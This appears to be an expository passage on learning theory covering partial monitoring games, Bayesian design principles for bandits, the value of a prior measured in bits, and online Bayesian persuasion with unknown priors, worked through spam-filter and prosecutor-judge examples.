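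| Action | Loss if the email is spam | Loss if it isn't | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the inbox | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Put it in the spam folder | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Ask the recipient | $c$ | $c$ | Whether it is spam |

Assume each email is spam with the same unknown probability. Sending emails to the inbox is best if this probability is low, and sending them to the spam folder is best if it is high. If $c$ is below 1/2, asking is best for probabilities between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is above 1/2, asking is never best, but it is still the only way to learn anything.

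Partial monitoring games with finitely many actions and outcomes have only four possible rates of growth for the best worst-case regret, apart from constants and logarithms. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established this for two outcomes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for any finite number, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The spam filter can have any of the four rates, depending on the cost of asking:

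| Cost of asking | Name of the class | Growth of regret | Size for 10,000 emails, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Easy | $\sqrt T$ | 100 |
| Above 1/2 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| Asking is impossible | Hopeless | $T$ | 10,000 |

In a trivial game, one action is best under every outcome, so there is nothing to learn. In a hopeless game, no combination of signals reveals which action is better. Between these extremes, the rate depends on how much reward the decision-maker must give up to get the information.

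When $c=0.3$ and the spam rate is close to 0.3, the choice is between the inbox and asking, and asking is informative. If the two actions differ by $\Delta$ in expected loss, it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ answers to tell which is better. Each question adds at most $\Delta$ to the regret, so learning adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. The regret also can't exceed $\Delta T$. The smaller of these two limits is largest when $\Delta=1/\sqrt T$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$.

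Now take $c=1$ and a spam rate close to 1/2. The decision is between the inbox and the spam folder, and filing an email in either one gives no information about the spam rate. Each question loses about 1/2 more than filing the email would. After $m$ questions, the error in the estimated spam rate is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so filing emails in the wrong folder loses about that much per email. The total loss is of order $m+T/\sqrt m$, which is smallest when $m$ is of order $T^{2/3}$.

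The general conditions make the same distinction. A game is *globally observable* if the decision-maker can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions from the signals of some set of actions. In the spam game, for example, if each answer scores $+1$ for spam and $-1$ otherwise, the average score equals the inbox's loss minus the spam folder's. Two actions are *neighbours* if they can be best at the same time, with no third action separating the conditions under which each is best. A game is *locally observable* if the decision-maker can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours from the signals of those two actions alone. Apart from trivial games and some degenerate cases, locally observable games are easy, those that are only globally observable are hard, and those that are neither are hopeless.

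An ordinary bandit is an easy game because every action reveals its own reward. The same problem under full feedback is also easy, and the difference in regret between the two, a factor of about $\sqrt K$, is part of the constant. Balagopalan and colleagues give another easy game, in which a service answers each question with a cheap language model or an expensive one. Only the expensive model's answer reveals whether the cheap one was right, but the expensive model is also the better choice if the cheap one is wrong often enough. The bandit with an uninformative action has the same structure.

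The classification describes what the best algorithm can achieve, and a Bayesian algorithm may do far worse. In the hard version of the spam game, Thompson sampling never asks, because asking isn't the best action for any spam rate it could draw. If the rate is 40% or 60% with equal probability and the filter starts with this prior, the posterior never changes. The filter misclassifies half of all emails and loses 0.1 per email forever. This loss comes from how Thompson sampling chooses actions, since the prior is correct.

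Vanchinathan, Bartók and Krause, in *Efficient Partial Monitoring with Prior Information*, avoid this dependence on random draws in easy games. Their algorithm starts from a region that contains the true outcome probabilities and updates it as if the outcomes were normally distributed. It then takes the least-used action among those that are best for some outcome probabilities in the region. Regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the game. A decision-maker without prior knowledge can start from a region wide enough to contain every possibility.

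These results are for finite games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the classification to losses that are linear in unknown parameters. It still assumes finitely many actions, and it describes the full classification for continuous actions as an open question.

### Choosing a new belief in every round

The minimax theorem proves that a policy exists without constructing it. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, Xu and Zeevi (2023) construct policies with Bayesian updating. They replace the prior with an *algorithmic belief*, which the algorithm recomputes each round.

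Between rounds, the algorithm stores only the probability $q_t(k)$ that each action $k$ is the best, starting from $1/K$ for all of them. One version, Adaptive Posterior Sampling (APS), works as follows:

1. Among all joint distributions over the rewards and the best action, find the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss in this round}]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{updated probabilities of being best},\,q_t)\big].$$

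2. Draw an action from $q_t$ and observe its reward.
3. Update the belief from step 1 by Bayes' rule.
4. Store the updated probability that each action is the best as $q_{t+1}$, and discard the rest of the belief.

Here KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses. The objective favours beliefs under which the algorithm would lose a lot while learning little, and penalizes distance from $q_t$. Xu and Zeevi call this objective the *Algorithmic Information Ratio*.

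Maximizing this objective gives a guarantee about the real world, even though the belief may be false. Suppose action $k$ is really the best. In every environment, the expected loss in a round is at most the maximum of the objective plus $1/\eta$ times the expected rise in $\ln q_t(k)$. Since $q_t(k)$ starts at $1/K$ and can't exceed 1, its logarithm rises by at most $\ln K$ over the whole task. Hence

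$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\text{the sum of the maxima over all rounds}.$$

For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the right choice of $\eta$ gives APS regret of at most $\sqrt{8(K+1)T\ln K}$, or about 450 lost sales for the shop with ten advertisements and 1,000 customers. A second version, Adaptive Minimax Sampling (AMS), chooses the action probabilities that minimize the maximum of the objective, instead of drawing actions from $q_t$. Combining Xu and Zeevi's theorem with Russo and Van Roy's limit of $K/2$ on the squared loss per unit of information gives AMS a bound of $\sqrt{KT\ln K/2}$, which is again 107 lost sales for the shop. The minimax theorem proved only that a policy with this guarantee exists, and AMS is such a policy.

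AMS has to solve a new optimization problem with two opposing sides every round, which can be slow when there are many actions or models. For rewards of 0 or 1, Xu and Zeevi derive a simplified APS. In their simulations, it performed about as well as Thompson sampling when success rates were fixed. It did better when the rates changed, partly because it doesn't carry forward detailed beliefs about the rewards.

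### A prior on the best action alone

Another way to rely less on a prior is to specify less of it. In *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (Wang, 2025), the decision-maker states only the probability $Q_0(k)$ that each action $k$ is the best, and doesn't need a distribution for the rewards themselves.

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data given that action $k$ is the best, which normally means averaging over all the parameters for which this is true. Without a distribution for the parameters, there is nothing to average with. Wang instead uses the *profile likelihood*, the probability of the data under whichever of those parameters fit best:

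$$Q_t(k)\ \propto\ Q_0(k)\,\max_{\theta:\,k\text{ is best}}\,\Pr(\text{data}\mid\theta).$$

The algorithm, MINTS, draws an action from $Q_t$, observes the reward and recomputes $Q_t$. One well-fitting set of parameters counts as much in $Q_t$ as a large range of such sets, so $Q_t$ isn't a true posterior.

For two actions and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, there is a simple formula. If the actions have had $n_1$ and $n_2$ trials with averages $\bar x_1\ge\bar x_2$, the odds that action 1 is the best are the prior odds multiplied by

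$$\exp\left(\frac{(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)^2}{2\sigma^2(1/n_1+1/n_2)}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, equal prior odds and average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds in favor of the first action are 1.6 to 1 after 50 trials of each action and 148 to 1 after 500. Only the difference between the averages matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The prior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ caused trouble because it put most of its probability on average rewards near 0. MINTS avoids this problem because it puts no prior on the level of an action's reward. With equal prior probabilities for two actions, it chooses each half of the time until it has observed rewards from both.

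The method is most useful when the decision-maker knows something about the problem's structure. Suppose a shop can charge 1, 2, 3 or 4, and long records show that 90% of customers buy at a price of 1 and 20% at a price of 2. Nobody who refuses to pay 2 would pay 3 or 4, so those prices earn at most 0.6 and 0.8 per customer, less than the 0.9 that the shop earns at a price of 1. A prior with independent purchase rates leaves out this relationship between prices, and it is hard to construct one that includes it and is still easy to update. With the profile likelihood, the shop only has to restrict the maximization to purchase rates that fall as the price rises. Any such rates that make 3 or 4 the best price fit the records badly, so MINTS gives those prices very little probability without trying them.

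Wang proves that MINTS with equal prior probabilities has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ on an ordinary bandit, and of order $\log T$ when the gaps between the actions are fixed. The rewards don't have to be normal, as long as extreme values are rare enough. The proof doesn't cover the pricing problem or unequal prior probabilities, and a confident but wrong $Q_0$ can still increase regret. If the better of two actions has a prior probability of 0.01, MINTS takes about 100 rounds on average to try it for the first time, just like Thompson sampling with the two-model prior.

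MINTS and APS both choose each action with the current probability that it is the best. This is a weakness in the hard version of the spam game, where asking the recipient is never the best action. MINTS therefore stops asking after the first round at the latest. APS may ask, since it starts with equal probabilities for all the actions, but its guarantee gives no useful bound here. The general form of that guarantee depends on how much Thompson sampling can lose per unit of information, and in this game Thompson sampling can lose without learning anything. AMS weighs each action's loss against the information it provides, so it can ask in order to learn.

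### What a correct prior is worth in bits

Doing without a prior means starting with less information, and Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, quantify how much regret this adds. They measure information about the best action in bits. If all $K$ actions are equally likely to be the best, identifying it takes $\log_2K$ bits, or 3 bits for eight actions. If a decision-maker gathers at most $R$ bits during the task, the worst-case Bayes regret is at least of order

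$$\sqrt{KT\,\frac{\log_2K}{R}}.$$

If the decision-maker gathers all $\log_2K$ bits of information, the lower bound on regret is the familiar $\sqrt{KT}$. With eight actions, $\log_2K$ is 3, and a decision-maker who gathers only 0.75 bits has a lower bound twice as high. One who gathers no information has regret proportional to $T$. The corresponding upper bound for Thompson sampling is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log_2K}$, which is about 1.7 for eight actions. In a simulation of three algorithms, including APS, one of eight actions had a success rate of 0.55 and the rest had 0.45. The algorithms that gathered information faster also had less regret.

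If the best of $K$ actions has entropy $H$ under a correct prior, the decision-maker starts with $\log_2K-H$ of the $\log_2K$ bits needed to identify it. For ten advertisements, a prior that gives one of them a 99% chance of being the best lowers the entropy from 3.32 bits to 0.11, so it provides 3.2 bits. This lower entropy reduced Russo and Van Roy's bound from 107 lost sales to 20.

That comparison was between upper bounds, but Shufaro and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KHT/\log_2K}$, which has the same dependence on $H$. This supports the conclusion that regret can fall in proportion to $\sqrt H$, although the constants are unspecified. The proof assumes that the decision-maker's choices reflect a minimum amount of information in every round. Thompson sampling doesn't satisfy this in the first round, when it chooses each action with exactly its prior probability of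 being the best.

A wrong prior makes decisions worse, and how much worse depends on the feedback. In the bandit with two models, each halving of the true model's prior probability adds one bit of misplaced confidence. Going from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling by about 32 in a long enough task, but only by 1.4 under full feedback.

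## Persuading someone when the prior is unknown

Sometimes a decision-maker needs someone else to act. A website can recommend a film, but the user decides whether to watch it. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this situation, *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. In this model, a *sender* who knows the state of the world chooses what to reveal about it to a *receiver*, whose action then affects them both. The sender needs a prior to predict how the receiver will react.

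### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

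The prosecutor can get more convictions by revealing less. Before each case, the prosecutor commits to a *signalling scheme*, a rule known to the judge that sets the probability of each message in each state. The best scheme recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and, at random, for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It therefore recommends conviction in $0.3+0.7\times 3/7=60\%$ of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 1/2 and the judge convicts them all. This scheme is *persuasive*, meaning that the receiver does best by following every recommendation.

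In earlier sections, the unknown parameters stayed fixed for a whole task. Here the state, guilty or innocent, is drawn anew from the prior in each of the $T$ rounds, so a prosecutor who knows the prior has nothing left to learn. The papers in this section mostly compare the sender with one who knows whatever the actual sender doesn't. When only the prior is unknown, regret is therefore the payoff the sender loses by not knowing the prior.

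### What an error does

Suppose the prosecutor uses this scheme but the true guilt rate is 0.25, and the judge knows it. After a recommendation to convict, the judge's posterior is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times 3/7}\approx0.44,$$

so the judge acquits everyone. With the right scheme, the prosecutor would have won half of the cases.

Underestimating the share of guilty defendants does much less harm than overestimating it. A prosecutor who assumes a share of 0.25 recommends conviction for only a third of innocent defendants. If the true share is 0.3, the judge still follows the recommendations and convicts about 53% of defendants instead of 60%.

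If the prosecutor overestimates the guilt rate even slightly, the judge never convicts, because the best scheme leaves the judge exactly at the threshold for conviction. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound limits the damage from a small error in a short task, but it doesn't apply here because it excludes greedy rules like the judge's.

The prosecutor can protect against the error by using the scheme for 0.25, which is persuasive for every guilt rate from 0.25 to 0.3. In general, if the true rate is $\mu$ and the lowest rate the prosecutor allows for is $\mu-e$, the safe scheme loses

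$$\frac{e}{1-\mu+e}$$

convictions per case. This is 0.067 for $e=0.05$. Allowing for rates as low as 0.05 would reduce convictions to 34%, hardly more than revealing the truth. Kosterina has studied a one-round version of this problem, in which the sender knows their own prior but knows only a set that contains the receiver's, and plans for the worst prior in that set.

The judge benefits from the prosecutor's caution. With a guilt rate of 0.3, acquitting everyone gives the right verdict in 70% of cases. The prosecutor's best scheme doesn't improve on this, because the judge convicts an innocent defendant in 30% of cases. Under the safe scheme that share falls to 23%, so 77% of verdicts are right.

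### Staying persuasive while learning

A prosecutor who sees whether each defendant is guilty can estimate the guilt rate from past cases. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, give an algorithm for this that works with any finite number of states and actions. In each round $t$, the sender does the following:

1. Estimate the prior from the states seen so far, and keep every prior within a distance $\varepsilon_t$ of the estimate. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.
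2. Among the schemes that are persuasive for all these priors, choose the one with the highest expected reward under the estimate.
3. Observe the state, send the recommendation and update the estimate.

At first the set contains every possible prior, so the sender reveals the truth, which is always persuasive. The set's radius $\varepsilon_t$ then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, and the sender can reveal less.

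The sender sees the state in every round, whatever they recommend, so they keep learning even when they plan for the least favourable prior. This algorithm therefore doesn't need optimism, unlike the one in the previous section that rejects candidate priors.

Zu and colleagues assume that the receiver doesn't know the prior either, so the receiver can't check whether a recommendation is persuasive. A platform that serves many users may still want to make persuasive recommendations to protect its reputation. The analysis assumes that receivers follow the recommendations.

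With high probability, the algorithm is persuasive in every round and has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The proof shows that staying persuasive for all priors within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate lowers the sender's expected payoff by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ per round. The constant is large if some state is rare, or if some action is best for the receiver only in a narrow range of beliefs. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, $\varepsilon_t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so these losses add up to order $\sqrt T$.

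The logarithm is needed because a failed recommendation loses so many convictions. If the prosecutor set the lowest plausible guilt rate two standard errors below the estimate, that rate would still be too high in about 2% of rounds, and the prosecutor would lose an average of 0.6 convictions in each. Any fixed number of standard errors fails in a fixed share of rounds, so the number must grow slowly with $T$.

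The theorem's radius is very conservative for ordinary numbers of cases. With 10,000 cases, limiting the chance of ever being unpersuasive to 1% under the theorem requires a radius so large that the prosecutor reveals the truth in roughly the first 1,200. The prosecutor loses about 1,900 convictions in total, compared with 3,000 from always revealing the truth. With a margin of three standard errors, the loss would be about 370, including the convictions lost when persuasion occasionally fails.

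Zu and colleagues also prove that no persuasive algorithm can have regret below order $\sqrt T$ in general. After observing $T$ states, a sender can't reliably distinguish two priors that differ by about $1/\sqrt T$. The sender must therefore use schemes that are persuasive under both, which can add regret of order $1/\sqrt T$ in every round. The proof uses an example in which the receiver takes the sender's preferred actions only in two very narrow ranges of beliefs. The lower bound still holds even if the sender is allowed to be unpersuasive in a small share of rounds.

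### When the receiver makes a series of decisions

Revealing the truth is no longer a safe starting point if the receiver must act before the state is settled. Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a longer road before anyone knows whether the bridge will be open. The best choice depends on how often the bridge is open. A navigation app has no data about this on the first day, so either recommendation might be against the driver's interests.

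Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, study persuasion with an unknown prior when the receiver's decisions alternate with random events. The sender sees the events as they happen and recommends an action at each decision. The receiver plans ahead, so a recommendation is persuasive only if no later departure from the sender's advice would be better for the receiver. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee that, with high probability, its recommendations will be persuasive in every round.

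They therefore assume that the receiver follows the recommendations anyway, and measure the *receiver's regret*, which is the total reward the receiver loses compared with the best way of departing from the recommendations. With full feedback, where the sender learns how every random event would have turned out, both the sender's and the receiver's regret can be of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

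With bandit feedback, the sender sees only the events the receiver encounters. If the app never sends anyone to the bridge, it gets no data on whether the bridge was open. The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues therefore explores every part of the problem in its first $T^\alpha$ rounds, where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. Afterwards, it uses only schemes that are nearly persuasive according to its estimates.

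The exploration adds order $T^\alpha$ to both regrets. It leaves an error of order $T^{-\alpha/2}$ in the estimated probabilities, and the receiver bears this error in all the remaining rounds, for a total of order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$. The paper also proves that no algorithm can keep the sender's regret below order $T^\alpha$ and the receiver's below order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$ at the same time. For 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

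| $\alpha$ | Sender's regret | Receiver's regret with this algorithm | Lower bound on the receiver's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 464 | 464 | 464 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 |

Exploring more helps the receiver until $\alpha$ reaches 2/3. Beyond that, the receiver loses more from bad recommendations during exploration than it gains from better estimates. Bernasconi and colleagues suspect that a less wasteful way of exploring would close the gap in the last row.

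### Learning the prior from the receiver's reactions

A receiver who knows the prior reveals something about it with every decision. Li and Lin's *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) uses this fact in a problem where a new receiver arrives each round. All the receivers know the true prior, and the sender knows their utilities but doesn't need to see the state.

Suppose the prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and a fraction $q$ of the innocent ones. With a guilt rate of 0.3, the judge follows the recommendation if $q$ is at most $3/7\approx0.43$. If the prosecutor tries $q=0.5$, the judge acquits, so the limit is lower. If the prosecutor then tries $q=0.25$, the judge convicts, so the limit is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such tests locate the limit to within 0.001. They take about 17 cases, because the prosecutor learns only from cases in which they recommend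 conviction. Estimating the guilt rate to the same precision by observing which defendants are guilty would take more than 800,000 cases.

When there are more states and actions, Li and Lin run this kind of search on pairs of states to find the ratios of their prior probabilities. They then compute the best scheme for the estimated prior and adjust it slightly so that it is persuasive for all nearby priors. The regret is of order $\log T$. In the court example, if the prosecutor knows that each state has a probability of at least 0.25, the bound is about 510 lost convictions for 10,000 cases and 615 for a million.

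This is compatible with the lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ from Zu and colleagues. Their receivers don't know the prior, so the receivers' actions contain no information about it. The judge's verdicts are informative because the judge knows the prior that the prosecutor is trying to learn.

If the receiver has only two actions and the sender always prefers the same one, regret can be as low as $\log\log T$. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, explain the improvement by comparing the sender to a seller who posts prices. The seller loses a little money by asking slightly too little, but loses the whole sale by asking too much. Binary search ignores this difference, and about half of its tests may fail. Their algorithm instead approaches the limit from the safe side in small steps. When a step goes too far, the algorithm returns to the last successful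 value and squares the step length before continuing.

If the limit lies in an interval of length $\delta$, steps of length $\delta^2$ require at most about $1/\delta$ tests. Each successful test loses at most about $\delta$, so the total loss from successful tests is at most a constant. At most one test fails before the steps become smaller. If the first steps have length 1/2, the next have lengths 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Five step lengths are enough for 10,000 rounds, and six are enough for a billion.

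In the main model of Pan and colleagues, both sides know the prior, but the receiver gives too little weight to evidence. The receiver's belief moves only a fraction $\alpha^*$ of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, and the sender has to learn this fraction. If the judge's belief moves only half of the way from 0.3 to the correct posterior, that posterior must be at least 0.7 for the judge to convict, and the highest possible conviction rate falls from 60% to 43%. If $\alpha^*$ is below about 0.29, even proof of guilt doesn't persuade the judge.

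With more than two actions, a cautious scheme no longer guarantees a small loss. The receiver may take the sender's preferred action only in a narrow range of beliefs, so revealing too much fails as badly as revealing too little. Li and Lin use such an example, with two states and three actions, to prove that regret of order $\log T$ is unavoidable in general.

### A receiver who anticipates the learning

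These searches work if each receiver cares only about the present round. If the same judge hears every case, they may acquit someone they believe to be guilty so that the prosecutor underestimates the prior. In later cases, the prosecutor then recommends convicting fewer innocent defendants, which gives the judge more accurate information.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) limits this manipulation by delaying its effect. After each informative decision, the sender waits several rounds before changing the scheme. A receiver who discounts future rewards then gains too little from misleading the sender to accept a substantial loss now. The receiver might still mislead the sender when the two actions are almost equally good, but this causes only a small error in the estimate. Regret is of order $\log^2T$, and a lower bound shows that the discounting is necessary.

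The receiver's prior in this model can be wrong. The sender knows the true distribution of states but has to learn what the receiver believes, so more data on the states would not help. If 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes 25% are, the sender can learn the judge's belief only from the judge's reactions.

### When the sender doesn't know the receiver's utilities

The searches above infer a belief from the receiver's reaction, which requires knowing the receiver's utilities. Suppose the prosecutor finds that the judge follows recommendations up to $q=3/7$. The guilt rate could be 0.3, with a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, or it could be 0.2, with a judge whose threshold is about 0.37.

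*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sender often doesn't need to separate the prior from the receiver's utilities. In its model, the receiver knows both, while the sender knows neither but sees the state and the receiver's action in each round. To compare two actions, the receiver multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the message in that state and by the difference in utility, then adds up the results. The sender can therefore predict the receiver's reactions using only the products of prior probabilities and utility differences, which can be learned directly. The sender still needs the prior to calculate their own expected reward, and estimates it from the observed states.

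With $S$ states and $K$ actions for the receiver, the regret is of order

$$\binom{S+K}{S}K^{3/2}S^3\sqrt T,$$

apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of digits in the prior and the utilities. For a fixed number of states, the bound grows polynomially with the number of actions, and vice versa. If both grow together, it grows exponentially. Even with two states and two actions, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ is about 136, so the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 18,000 rounds.

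The paper proves that both the exponential growth and the $\sqrt T$ are unavoidable in general. The exponential growth comes from problems in which the sender's preferred action is best for the receiver at only one of exponentially many candidate beliefs. The sender would have to search for this belief even if it knew the prior.

The $\sqrt T$ comes from two problems with slightly different priors that the receiver's reactions don't help tell apart, whatever the sender signals. Only the observed states distinguish them, and they do so slowly. Li and Lin avoid this case because their sender knows the utilities and their other assumptions ensure that the receiver's reactions reveal the prior.

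Bacchiocchi and colleagues also calculate how many rounds the sender needs to find a scheme within $\gamma$ of the best one. The number grows with $1/\gamma^2$ if the prior is unknown and with $1/\gamma$ if it is known. For $\gamma = 0.01$, knowing the prior reduces the number of rounds by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

A sender who has only one round can't learn the receiver's utilities. Planning for the worst possible receiver is useless, because that receiver never does what the sender wants. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) looks for the scheme with the smallest worst-case regret when the receiver decides whether to adopt a proposal. If the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states but not the exact utilities, this scheme's regret is at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of the largest possible reward. If the sender doesn't know the ranking, the worst-case regret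 approaches the largest possible reward as the number of states grows.

### A receiver with another source of information

A judge may also hear a witness whom the prosecutor knows nothing about. Suppose the testimony is incriminating for 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones. Before any recommendation, the judge then puts the probability of guilt at about 0.46 if the testimony was incriminating and 0.125 if it was not. To the prosecutor, this is like facing a judge whose prior changes at random from case to case.

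Under the original scheme, the judge now convicts only when the testimony is incriminating, so the conviction rate is 36%. A prosecutor who knew how the witness behaves would recommend conviction for 6/7 of the innocent defendants instead of 3/7. The judge would still convict after incriminating testimony, and the conviction rate would rise to 48%.

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives an algorithm for learning about such a source when the receiver has two actions. The receiver knows the prior and how reliable the source is. The sender knows the prior, the utilities and the number of different messages the source can send, but not how likely each message is in each state. In each round, the sender sees the state and the receiver's action, but never the private message.

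The algorithm varies the belief that the sender's own message would produce and records how often the receiver takes each action in each state. In the example, the judge never convicts when this belief is below 1/3, convicts 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and convicts everyone when it is 3/4 or higher. Each jump in the conviction rates occurs where one of the witness's messages changes the verdict, and the size of the jump shows how likely that message is in each state. The sender finds the jumps by repeatedly dividing the range of beliefs, then commits to a scheme that allows for the remaining error.

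The regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, and grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and private messages, but computing the final scheme can take exponential time. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$. Learning is slower than in Li and Lin's search, where a single verdict settles each test. Here the verdict also depends on the witness, so the prosecutor has to repeat each test many times to estimate how often the judge convicts. States that are rare at a given belief require even more repetitions.
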